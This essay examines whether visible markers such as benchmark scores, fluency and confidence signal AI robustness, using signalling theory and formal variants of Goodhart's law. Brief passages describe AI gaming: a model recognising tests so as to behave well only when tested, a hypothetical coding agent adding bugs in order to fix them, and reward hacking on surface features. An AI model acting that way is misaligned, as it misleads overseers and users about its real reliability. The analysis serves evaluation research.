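# Whether visible quality markers in AI systems reliably indicate underlying robustness

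## What a quality marker is and what it could tell us

People who choose, buy or regulate AI systems judge them by what they can see, such as a test score, a fluent answer, a confident tone or a plausible explanation. They usually want to know whether the system will keep working when users phrase things differently, when the data change or when somebody tries to break it, but they cannot observe that directly. A quality marker is an observable feature of a model or its outputs that people take as a sign of quality. The target property is the hidden property that the marker is supposed to indicate, often robustness, which means keeping performance when conditions change. A proxy is a measured quantity that someone uses in place of the target property, as when a buyer treats a model's test accuracy as its reliability at work.

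A quality marker such as a test score can fail to show that one model is more robust than another. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models questions from four test sets, then asked the same questions in other words, after filtering out rewordings that changed the meaning. On a set of mathematics problems, two small language models, Qwen-3 1.7B and Qwen-3 8B, solved 80.7% and 81.1% in the original wording (the names give their size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts). Those scores gave no reason to think either model was more reliable. Averaged over all the wordings, however, the smaller model fell to 73.5% and the larger one rose to 82.3%. The smaller model's results conflicted across wordings on 21% of the problems, compared with 9% for the larger one. The sample held only 152 problems, so the exact figures are imprecise.

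### Robust to what

The word "robust" is incomplete until someone adds what the system is robust to. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define the term through four choices: what should stay stable (T), what changes (M), how far it may change (the domain D) and how much movement in T is acceptable (the tolerance α). T is robust to M if

$$d\big(T,\ T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } D$$

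where d measures distance and do(M)=m stands for someone setting M to the value m. In the mathematics example, let T be the share of correct answers averaged over wordings, M the wording, D the rewordings that preserve meaning and α two percentage points. The larger model passes and the smaller one fails. If T is instead the result on each single problem, with no tolerance at all, both fail.

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that a fixed safety margin around every input is too strict a requirement for robustness. Suppose that whenever a model that reads handwritten digits labels an image "2", it must give the same label to every image within some small distance ε. Suppose also that any realistic image can be morphed gradually into any other through realistic images. If we move from a 2 towards a 3 in steps smaller than ε, the first step cannot change the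 label, and neither can any later one, so the model must label the 3 as a "2". A behaviour can meet the requirement only if the model shows it on every input or on none. Hornischer thinks a probabilistic notion of robustness is a promising alternative. Given the proof, a quality marker can indicate at most robustness within stated limits.

### Four kinds of change

Most research on robustness concerns one of four kinds of change. The first is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it is later used on. Freiesleben and Grote describe a system that graded diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor. Evaluators therefore distinguish in-distribution accuracy, measured on new examples from the same source as the training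 data, from out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on examples from a different source.

Common corruptions are ordinary damage not intended as an attack, such as compression, blur or a change in brightness. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, found that a frosted-glass blur cut an image classifier's accuracy by 9.4%. The equivalent for language models is rewording, since a "similar" input can be one with the same meaning.

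Deliberate attacks differ from all of these because an attacker searches for the single worst change allowed within some limit. An input altered this way so that the model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. The standard illustration is a small sticker that makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Corruption isn't chosen to fool the model, so the relevant measure is average accuracy over many changes. A model can have a high average even if, for nearly every input, a small change within the limit would make it fail.

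This is one reason a marker of one kind of robustness need not be a marker of another, and experiments on images support this. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), networks trained on one synthetic corruption were mostly robust only to that corruption, and robustness to corruptions did not bring robustness to real shifts in the data. Networks trained against attacks became worse at handling some corruptions, such as changes in contrast. Other studies had found some benefit from such training, and *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) describes a lack of agreement in the literature on whether it helps.

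The evidence on language models is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the two properties in one model and a positive one in another, but it compared only three or four methods per benchmark, too few to establish the direction of the correlation. According to the review in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a model that withstands word substitutions can remain weak against paraphrases or changes to single characters. Which of two models is more robust can also depend on the type of change, even when the changes preserve meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score over six tests by at most 0.38 percentage points, and that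 of GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, by 5.66. When they added stray spaces, line breaks and quotation marks to the prompt, Claude's score fell by 1.87 points and GPT-5's by only 0.77.

Newer systems with equal scores can also differ in robustness. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, by removing, adding or falsifying some of the information they relied on, a harsher change than rewording. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 with clean inputs, but with altered inputs Hunyuan lost 15.5% of its score and Qwen lost 43.1%. Several of its authors work for Tencent, which makes Hunyuan, but the paper also reports a second set of tasks on which Hunyuan lost more than Qwen, 48.1% against 40.8%. Both models started from much lower scores on those tasks,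 and Hunyuan still scored higher with altered inputs, 8.3 against 7.1. Even so, a buyer who took the first result as a marker of general robustness would have wrongly expected Hunyuan to lose the smaller share of its score on the second set. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) accordingly asks auditors to state whether they are testing for attacks, other changes or both, and under exactly which conditions.

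### A claim and its converse

People often mistake evidence that robust models have a marker for evidence that models with the marker are robust. Research on image classifiers offers a clear example. Researchers can compute which changes to an image's pixels would most raise a classifier's score for a label such as "dog", and then make those changes. With an ordinary network, the result is grainy noise, but with a network trained against attacks, it looks like a dog. Researchers call this trait perceptually aligned gradients. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports the same trait in classifiers made robust by a different method.

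All of that supports the first claim, that robust networks have the trait. Someone who sees the trait in an unfamiliar network needs the second claim, that networks with the trait are robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, pointed out that nobody had tested it. They trained classifiers to have the trait without showing them any attacked images, and these resisted attacks better than ordinary classifiers. Their separate experiment showed that the second claim held for that marker and that way of producing it.

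Steady behaviour under a test is a marker, and it can arise for more than one reason. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model both maintained their positions when users expressed scepticism about science. Measurements inside the networks showed that Qwen represented the scepticism and countered it, while Mistral never clearly represented it. Mistral could give way under sustained pressure or on a different subject.

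### What a marker does to the odds

Bayes' rule connects the two claims. Suppose that 20% of models are robust to some named change, that 90% of robust models show a marker, and that 30% of fragile ones show it too. Then

$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{marker}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 0.43$$

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are robust, and that 180 of the robust models and 240 of the 800 fragile ones carry the marker. Only 180 of the 420 marked models are then robust, about 43%, even though 90% of robust models have the marker. The marker is still informative, since the probability that a model is robust was 20% before we knew it had the marker. The absence of the marker is more informative, because only 20 of the 580 unmarked models are robust, about 3%.

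How much the marker tells us depends on the ratio between the two rates, which here is 90 to 30, or three to one. For a marked model to be 90% likely to be robust, the ratio would have to be 36 to one, so no more than 2.5% of fragile models could show the marker. Few visible features are that rare among fragile models. One way to reach that ratio is differential cost, meaning that the marker is harder to show for a sender who lacks the property.

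If developers of fragile models learn what buyers look for, and 90% of those models come to show the marker too, the marked group grows to 900 models, of which 180 are robust. The probability that a marked model is robust falls back to 0.20, the base rate a buyer would have used without the marker. Raising the marker without improving the target property is called gaming. Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, is the general warning against it. Aiming at a marker can also lead developers to improve both the marker and the target property. If half of the fragile models became robust, and robust and fragile models still showed the marker at their original rates, 660 models would carry it and 82% of those would be robust. The number of marked models rises in both cases, so a rising count is not enough to distinguish gaming from improvement.

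### Kinds of marker and kinds of evidence

Benchmark scores are the most familiar quality markers. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which together stand in for some ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "construct validity" for the degree to which the score supports claims about that ability. There is a reasonable case for treating scores as a sign of robustness. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) found a strong positive correlation between how well models do a task and how consistently they answer equivalent versions of it. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on reworded versions of six benchmarks and found that scores dropped significantly while the models' ranking stayed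 fairly stable. A score may therefore be a decent guide to which of two models is better while poorly predicting how often either will be right.

Style covers fluency, length, layout and tone. It matters because answers with no single correct form need a rater, often an AI judge, which is a model that grades other models' outputs. Bean and colleagues found AI judges in 17.1% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed. Style also matters in training from human feedback, in which people compare answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. Because people rate answers slowly, developers usually train a reward model to predict their preferences, then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters favour polished answers, this process pushes the main model towards polish.

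Confidence may be a stated probability, a tone or simply the absence of doubt. Xu and colleagues read the full records of 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which one agent failed with altered inputs after succeeding on the same task with clean ones. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. However, the audit covered only failures. Without knowing how often the agent also expressed no doubt when it succeeded, we cannot tell how well the absence of doubt predicts success.

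Explanations, including the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, count as markers because readers assume that this reasoning produced the answer. Other markers are measurements taken inside the network. Liu and colleagues measured how far compressing or blurring an image moves a model's numerical representation of it, and found that average accuracy on the altered images varied roughly linearly with that distance.

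Different research designs supply different parts of the Bayes calculation. Theory can derive the conditions under which fragile systems would not show a marker, but it cannot establish that a given marker meets them. Comparisons across many models estimate how often a marker and robustness occur together, but only for the models sampled and the incentives at the time. They don't show whether increasing the marker would also increase robustness. Experiments can test this by giving a model the marker and then measuring its robustness. Retests with harder questions measure how much of a good result remains after that particular change.

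Studies of human and AI judges can isolate how surface features affect a rating when the substance stays the same, and so show how easily a fragile model might get the marker. Observing systems in real use captures the conditions that matter, but so many of them vary at once that causes are hard to separate. Reviews of measurement matter for every other design, because if the robustness test does not measure robustness, the 90% and 30% figures are both wrong.

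## Why some signals are honest and others are not

A marker is strong evidence of robustness only if few fragile models have it. Developers of fragile models also gain by displaying it, so the marker is reliable only if something stops them. Economists have studied the same problem in job applicants, and biologists have studied it in animals. They call a marker an honest signal if it carries reliable information even though its sender gains from being believed.

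### Spence's job market

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can see how much education applicants have but cannot tell how productive they are before hiring them. In its example, workers in one group each produce 1 and workers in the other each produce 2, regardless of their education. Reaching education level y takes y in money, time and effort for the less productive group, and y/2 for the more productive group.

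The employer starts by guessing that anyone with an education level of at least y\* will produce 2 and that everyone else will produce 1, and offers wages to match. Education affects the wage only by reaching y\*, so every applicant chooses either 0 or y\*. The less productive workers choose 0 if 1 > 2 − y\*, and the more productive ones choose y\* if 2 − y\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2. The employer then hires people, observes what they produce and finds that the guess was right. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming, and a market that keeps reproducing them is in equilibrium.

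The same reasoning applies to other markers. Suppose a sender gains 10 points from being believed, each unit of the marker takes 1 point from a strong sender and 2 from a weak one, and receivers trust anyone who shows at least L units. The strong sender gains overall if L is below 10, and the weak sender loses if L is above 5, so any L between 5 and 10 separates the two. At 6 units, the strong sender would gain 4 points and the weak one would lose 2. At 4 units, both would gain, so both would show the marker and receivers would learn nothing from it.

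If some new technology cuts both costs to a tenth, a weak sender can show 6 units for 1.2, and the old threshold stops working. Receivers now have to ask for between 50 and 100 units. The strong sender still spends at least 5 in total, as before, so a fall in costs need not ruin a signal if the marker can rise tenfold. Many markers can't, since a test score stops at 100%. If the two costs become equal, no threshold works at all. Writing V for the value of being believed and c for the cost of a unit, with s for strong and w for weak, the condition is

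$$\frac{V_w}{c_w} < L < \frac{V_s}{c_s}$$

With equal values and equal costs, L would have to be both above and below the same number.

Spence adds that a signal has to be easier to acquire for people with more of the particular ability the employer cares about, so a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. By the same logic, a marker that is easier to acquire for models that withstand rewording may be no easier to acquire for models that withstand attack.

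Generative AI has made a signal easier to produce in a real job market. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before applicants widely used language models, written proposals on a freelance platform predicted both which applicants employers wanted and how much effort those workers put in. Afterwards, proposals were much weaker predictors of employer demand, and those written with the platform's own AI tool predicted lower effort. The paper describes this evidence as suggestive, and other things may have changed between the two periods.

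*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares workers on a platform that gave only some of them a tool for writing cover letters. Access led workers to tailor their letters more closely to the job. After the tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and it fell more among experienced employers. Employers relied more on work histories instead, which an unreliable worker can't produce quickly.

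Receivers do not always adjust when AI makes a signal easy to produce. According to *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages. This may be because someone reading a stranger's message often gets no feedback on whether their impression was right, whereas employers see how a job turns out.

### The handicap principle and its critics

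Biologists faced the same puzzle over traits such as the peacock's train. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that the train is an honest signal because it is a burden. A male who has survived with one has passed a test, so a female who chooses him can be sure of his quality. Zahavi later extended this idea, the handicap principle, to all signals. He argued that a signal must burden the signaller, and even be wasteful, to be reliable. Richard Dawkins objected that, by this logic, selection should favour males with one leg and one eye. Early mathematical models also failed to support the 1975 proposal.

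Opinion changed in 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which the same increase in a signal reduces the fitness of low-quality males more than that of high-quality males. Honest signalling was stable in the model, and Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right. Most biologists accepted this.

Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that Grafen's model supports a different idea, that signals stay honest because their cost differs between the two kinds of male. The same is true in Spence's model, which they consider nearly identical. Signalling has a positive cost for honest males only because Grafen also assumed that it costs the lowest-quality males nothing.

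The inequality above shows why cost alone does not make a signal honest. If a marker costs every sender 8 and being believed is worth 10 to each of them, they all gain by using it, so it reveals nothing about their quality. Signals can also be honest when costs are equal. If each unit of a signal costs everyone 1, but being believed is worth 10 to a strong sender and only 4 to a weak one, any required amount between 4 and 10 units separates them, because only the strong sender gains by meeting it. Penn and Számadó therefore attribute honesty to trade-offs between cost and benefit that differ with the sender's quality.

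*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the two explanations on 196 students in Budapest. In each of 20 rounds, a computer assigned each sender high or low quality. The sender chose one of two symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to hand over a prize. Senders earned 1,200 forints for getting the prize, and receivers earned the same for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

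In the condition designed to produce honesty, switching to the stronger signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints, more than the prize, and high-quality senders only 200. Senders signalled honestly 71% of the time in this condition, compared with 56% when switching cost both types 1,500 forints and 49% when it was free for both. The experimenters separately varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the stronger signal, used it for free or received 100 forints for it. Honesty rates were 60%, 57% and 59% respectively, with no significant difference.

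These results favour differential trade-offs over the handicap principle, but signalling was still far from fully honest. Even in the best condition, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders used the weaker signal, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used the stronger one.

A general proof followed in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023). Let B(z) be a sender's benefit from receiving an amount z of some resource, and let ẑ be the amount that a receiver would want to give a sender of quality q. Signalling is honest if the sender does best by asking for exactly ẑ. In the simplest case this requires adding to the benefit a trade-off function of the form

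$$T(q,z) = D(q) - B'(\hat z)(z-\hat z) - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}B''(\hat z)+\varepsilon\right)(z-\hat z)^2 + \dots$$

The term with B′ cancels what the sender would gain by asking for slightly more. When ε is above zero, the squared term makes any small departure from ẑ a loss. D(q), which is what an honest sender gains or loses by signalling, appears in neither condition, so it can be negative, zero or positive without affecting honesty. Honest signals can also be cost-free or even profitable in models where costs and benefits are multiplied together.

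The proof concerns equilibria and does not show that senders and receivers will reach one. The critique, the experiment and the proof also share an author, Szabolcs Számadó, although other theorists had already shown that honest signals need not be costly. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which the peacock's train did not hinder movement and males with longer trains took off faster.

A buyer who accepts this argument should ask what the same marker would have cost the developer of a fragile model, and whether it would still have been worth showing. This is the test of differential cost. High spending on a marker is not enough to pass it.

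### Signals that nobody can fake

An index is a marker that a sender cannot show without having the property it indicates, because the two are physically or logically linked. Biologists cite the calls of toads and stags, which are thought to reveal body size because anatomy limits the sounds an animal can make. In the inequality, a weak sender's cost is infinite, so the lower limit on the amount of the marker falls to zero and any visible amount distinguishes strong senders from weak ones.

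Spence used "index" more broadly, for any observable attribute that a person cannot alter, such as age, even though age may be unrelated to how well someone works. In the narrower sense, an index must also be linked to the quality it is taken to indicate.

That link is hard to establish. Some biologists believed that weak red deer stags were physically unable to roar like strong ones, while others argued that they could but would lose more than they gained. Penn and Számadó advise calling such traits putative indices until someone demonstrates the physical constraint. The distinction matters because weak senders who are able to fake a signal may start doing so when the benefit of being believed rises. If that benefit goes from 10 to 30 in the earlier example, weak senders will produce up to 15 units of the signal, and a threshold of 6 no longer keeps them out. A true index would still work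 because weak senders would be physically unable to fake it.

### Body symmetry as a marker of robustness

In biology, one candidate for a visible marker of robustness is fluctuating asymmetry, the small random differences between the left and right sides of an organism's body. Researchers have long used it to estimate developmental stability, the organism's ability to grow a consistent body despite genetic and environmental disturbances. The two sides share the same genes and largely the same environment, so differences between them should reflect errors in development.

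In *Formal models for the study of the relationship between fluctuating asymmetry and fitness*, Farrera (2022) explains why many researchers thought symmetry was an honest signal. Under the "good genes" hypothesis, perfect symmetry is so physiologically demanding that only individuals in excellent condition can achieve it. However, asymmetry can have other causes. Larger features that grow for longer have more chances to become uneven, and habits such as chewing on one side can affect the face.

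The evidence on body asymmetry as a signal is weak and uneven. Van Dongen, Sprengers and Helle (2012), in *Hand Asymmetry Does Not Relate to Key Life History Traits*, cite a review that found modest associations in humans between asymmetry and health problems, attractiveness and sexual behaviour, with an average effect size of about 0.3. The effects varied greatly between studies, and neither the body part measured nor the outcome studied explained the variation.

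Their own study compared the hand asymmetry of 209 Finnish women past menopause with seven outcomes, including number of children and age at first birth. No association remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the strongest was the opposite of what they had predicted. In Farrera's sample of 207 women from Chiapas, Mexico, those with more asymmetric faces had more children, which none of the three hypotheses being tested could explain.

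Critics of this research point to several statistical problems. Asymmetries are typically about 1% of a feature's size, so measurement error can easily obscure them. Handedness can also cause asymmetries, and 13 of the 21 hand measurements in the Finnish study differed systematically between left and right. The median human study has only 100 participants. Researchers have also tended to selectively report and publish significant results, which would make the average published effect too large.

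A more basic problem is that researchers want to know the spread of a distribution, but the difference between the two sides of a person's body is only a single draw from it. Someone with unstable development can have matching hands by luck. Van Dongen and colleagues estimated how closely their measurements reflected underlying differences in stability, and the average was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. Combining measurements from several fingers didn't solve this, because the asymmetries of neighbouring fingers were correlated.

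### Which AI markers pass the test

Checking whether a model gives the same answer to two wordings of one question has the same weakness as comparing two hands, because a fragile model will often give matching answers by luck. Requiring agreement on many questions makes this less likely. In the rewording experiment, the smaller Qwen model had a conflict rate of 21% and the larger one 9%. If problems were independent, the smaller model would get through 10 without a conflict about 9% of the time and the larger one about 39%, a ratio of about four to one. With 20 problems, the figures would be about 0.9% and 15%, or about 17 to one. Real problems resemble one another, as fingers do, so the true gain would be smaller. The 20-problem test would also reject the larger model most of the time.

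Fluency, length and formatting fail the test of differential cost because they are not more expensive for a fragile model to produce than for a robust one. Almost any current chat model writes fluent prose, and a one-line instruction can produce longer answers or neat headings. Longer answers cost more to generate, but the cost per word depends mainly on the model's size and the hardware, not on whether the answer would hold up if the prompt were reworded. Smaller models are usually cheaper to run. When the smaller model is also the more fragile one, as in the Qwen pair, length costs the fragile model less, so no length requirement could exclude it on cost and still admit the robust one.

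Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a company's statement of ethical commitment cannot by itself signal ethical intent. The statement would have to reliably accompany ethical conduct. One question Rosenstock asks about any signal is how hard it is to send without the associated action.

Whether a benchmark score is an honest signal depends on who has seen the questions. When the questions are new and secret, the developer of a weak model has to improve the model to raise its score, which should take more effort than a developer with a good model needs to score well. When the questions and answers are public, either developer can train on them with about the same effort. The same score can therefore be informative in the first month after a benchmark's release and nearly worthless a year later.

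A promise to pay customers for failures is a better candidate. Suppose a developer pays 1 for each failure, a robust model fails 5 times and a fragile one 15 times, and being believed to be robust is worth 10. The developer of the robust model would gain 5 by making the promise, while the developer of the fragile one would lose 5. The promise would cost almost nothing if the model almost never failed, so it can be honest without being a handicap. It works only if customers notice failures and someone enforces payment.

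Few AI markers come close to an index. The closest is certified robustness, a mathematical proof that changing an input within a stated limit won't alter the model's output. The proof doesn't cover larger changes. A correct answer to a new problem that a computer can check, such as factoring a large number, is an index of having solved that problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the model would solve a reworded version.

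### Who is the sender

Spence's applicants choose how much education to get and pay for it themselves. With AI, one party can choose the signal while another pays for it. Rosenstock lists organisations, individual developers and AI systems themselves as possible senders.

The developer is the closest match to a signaler, since it decides what to show and pays for it. But a developer may not know how robust its model is, and an overconfident one could offer a generous guarantee in good faith. A rich company can also afford more training runs and more attempts at a test, so an expensive marker may reflect the company's budget more than the model's quality.

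Reputation, however, gives some AI developers a reason to be honest that Spence's model leaves out. He assumed that job applicants are numerous and enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. A few large AI developers release new models several times a year, and a misleading claim about one model can reduce sales of the next.

If the training process is the sender, nobody chooses the signal. The analogy with animals can still hold, because an animal's signal can be honest without the animal knowing its own quality, as long as the signal varies with its condition. In training, the closest equivalent to the burden of producing a signal is how much the network has to change to score better. If a confident tone raises the score with less change than sounder reasoning would, training is likely to produce the tone first.

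Whether a marker seems reliable can depend on whether the developer or the model is treated as the sender. Training a model to behave well in every situation may be expensive for its developer, which would make good behaviour in a test look hard to fake. But a model that can recognise when it is being tested could behave well in the test with almost no difficulty.

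## What happens in theory when a marker becomes a target

A marker that separates robust models from fragile ones today may stop doing so once developers select or train models for it. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart warned in the context of monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody tries to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

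These statements leave open how much pressure it takes to make a marker unreliable, and whether aiming at the marker is merely useless or does harm. Mathematicians have answered both questions for some simple models. The answers depend on the kind of error in the marker, how that error relates to the target property, and optimisation pressure, meaning how hard developers have selected or trained a system to score well on the marker.

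### Four variants of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four effects that often occur together. One of them, regressional Goodhart, occurs because a high score is partly luck, so picking the top scorer also selects for luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small test. With 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

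Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimizing for a marker pushes it into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary models, those that answer consistently across rewordings may well be more reliable. But a model that answers "B" to every question is also perfectly consistent, even though its answers don't depend on the question. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate.

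Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the marker in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but padding an answer adds no information. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features. That reward rose from -0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

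Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals, such as a developer who learns which public test a buyer relies on and trains a model on the answers. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding them. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded for each bug it fixes might add bugs in order to fix them.

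### Picking the best of many candidates

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Let G be the goal, E the error and M = G + E the marker, where G and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The variance of M is 2, so its correlation with the goal is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Since G and E have the same distribution, neither should account for more of a given score than the other, and so

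$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{m}{2}$$

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest M. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. M has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's M averages about 4.6 and its G averages about 2.3. If the developer could see G directly and select on it, the winner's G would average about 3.24.

The winner's score is therefore twice its real value on average. Choosing it is still the right decision, because a random candidate is worth 0 on average and every other candidate has a lower expected value than the winner. More selection pressure also continues to raise the winner's expected real value. The highest-scoring of a million candidates averages a score of about 6.9 and a real value of about 3.4.

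*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives the general version for citation counts. If the marker's correlation with the goal is ρ, a score of m overstates the goal by (1 − ρ²)m on average. At ρ = 0.9, the overstatement is 19% of the score.

### When large errors are less rare

The result changes completely if extreme errors are more common. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Let G stay normal, but give E the density

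$$p(x) = \frac{2}{\pi(1+x^2)^2}$$

This error also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between marker and goal is still 0.71. But for a large score m, the expected goal is now about 4/m, which shrinks as the score grows.

| Score | Expected goal with normal error | Expected goal with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

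When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, each extra unit of either is harder to get than the last, so the most likely way to score 10 is a goal of 5 and an error of 5. That combination is about e²⁵ times as likely as a goal of 0 and an error of 10. With the heavy-tailed error, a goal above 5 still occurs only once in about 3.5 million draws, but an error above 10 occurs once in about 4,800, so almost every candidate that scores 10 has an ordinary goal value and a huge error.

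The best of 1,000 candidates now has an expected goal value of about 0.7, compared with 2.3 before. For the best of a million, the expected value is about 0.06, compared with 3.4. Measuring only the correlation would not have distinguished the two cases.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the result of picking the best of N candidates depends almost entirely on how the marker behaves in the top 1/N of scores. If the marker fails only in the top 0.1%, a developer who picks the best of 10 will hardly notice the failure, but one who picks the best of 1,000 will notice it.

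### Benign, weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how the correlation between marker and goal among the top scorers changes as that group shrinks. They did this for several combinations of goal and error, assuming that the two are independent.

When goal and error are both normal, this correlation falls to zero extremely slowly. When the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises and then levels off as selection pressure increases. If the error instead follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, the expected goal rises and then falls back to the average of unselected candidates, and the correlation among top scorers is negative during the fall. When goal and error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the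 marker is an excellent guide among top scorers.

They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of ρ = 0.9, that means keeping at least about half of them. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal as pressure to optimize the marker grows without limit.

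| Form | What happens to the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to its maximum, and the marker stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, though the correlation at the top falls to zero | Normal goal, normal error |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Limited goal, exponential or power-law error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal is lowest |

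The earlier paper used "strong" for any case with a negative correlation at the top, including cases where the goal only returns to its average. Under the later definitions, those cases are weak. In a weak case, too much pressure can at worst leave a buyer with a model no better than a random pick, while in a strong case it can leave them with the worst model available.

### When the error depends on the goal

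All of the weak and benign examples above assume that error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. If goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, then for high thresholds

$$E[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

The numerator a + c is also the covariance between marker and goal, so in this setting any marker that starts out positively correlated with the goal remains worth selecting on, however strong the selection pressure. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for goals that vary more than the error does, which guarantees a positive numerator.

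Other kinds of dependence are much worse. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a goal value of 1, and half are bad, with a goal value of 0. The marker's error is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. About 50% of good answers score above 1, compared with 31% of bad ones, so a modest threshold favours good answers. But above 6, bad answers outnumber good ones by about 4,700 to one. Gui and colleagues prove in general that, when error is normal but its spread depends on the goal, extreme selection leads to the goal value whose error has the widest spread. In one of their simulations, selection failed for this reason even though the marker's overall ranking accuracy was 83%.

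In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, the goal is exponentially distributed, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. The expected goal then falls towards zero, its minimum, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This reverses the usual pattern, so predicting the outcome requires knowing how the error and goal are linked as well as how heavy the error's tail is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage can be unlimited even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal.

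They also simulated a simple recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' marker correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The best setting scored 56,539 for satisfaction, but the setting the marker ranked first scored only 986.

### How well real markers fit the assumptions

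The evidence on tails is fairly reassuring. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined two reward models, which predict human preferences. Their scores for text written by a language model looked roughly normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt. Both observations concern the whole score, so they only suggest that the error within it is light-tailed too.

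Developers often penalise a model during training for moving away from its original behaviour, but this safeguard would not be enough if errors did have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed error, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while barely changing its behaviour overall and becoming no more useful. It only has to produce a rare output with an enormous error.

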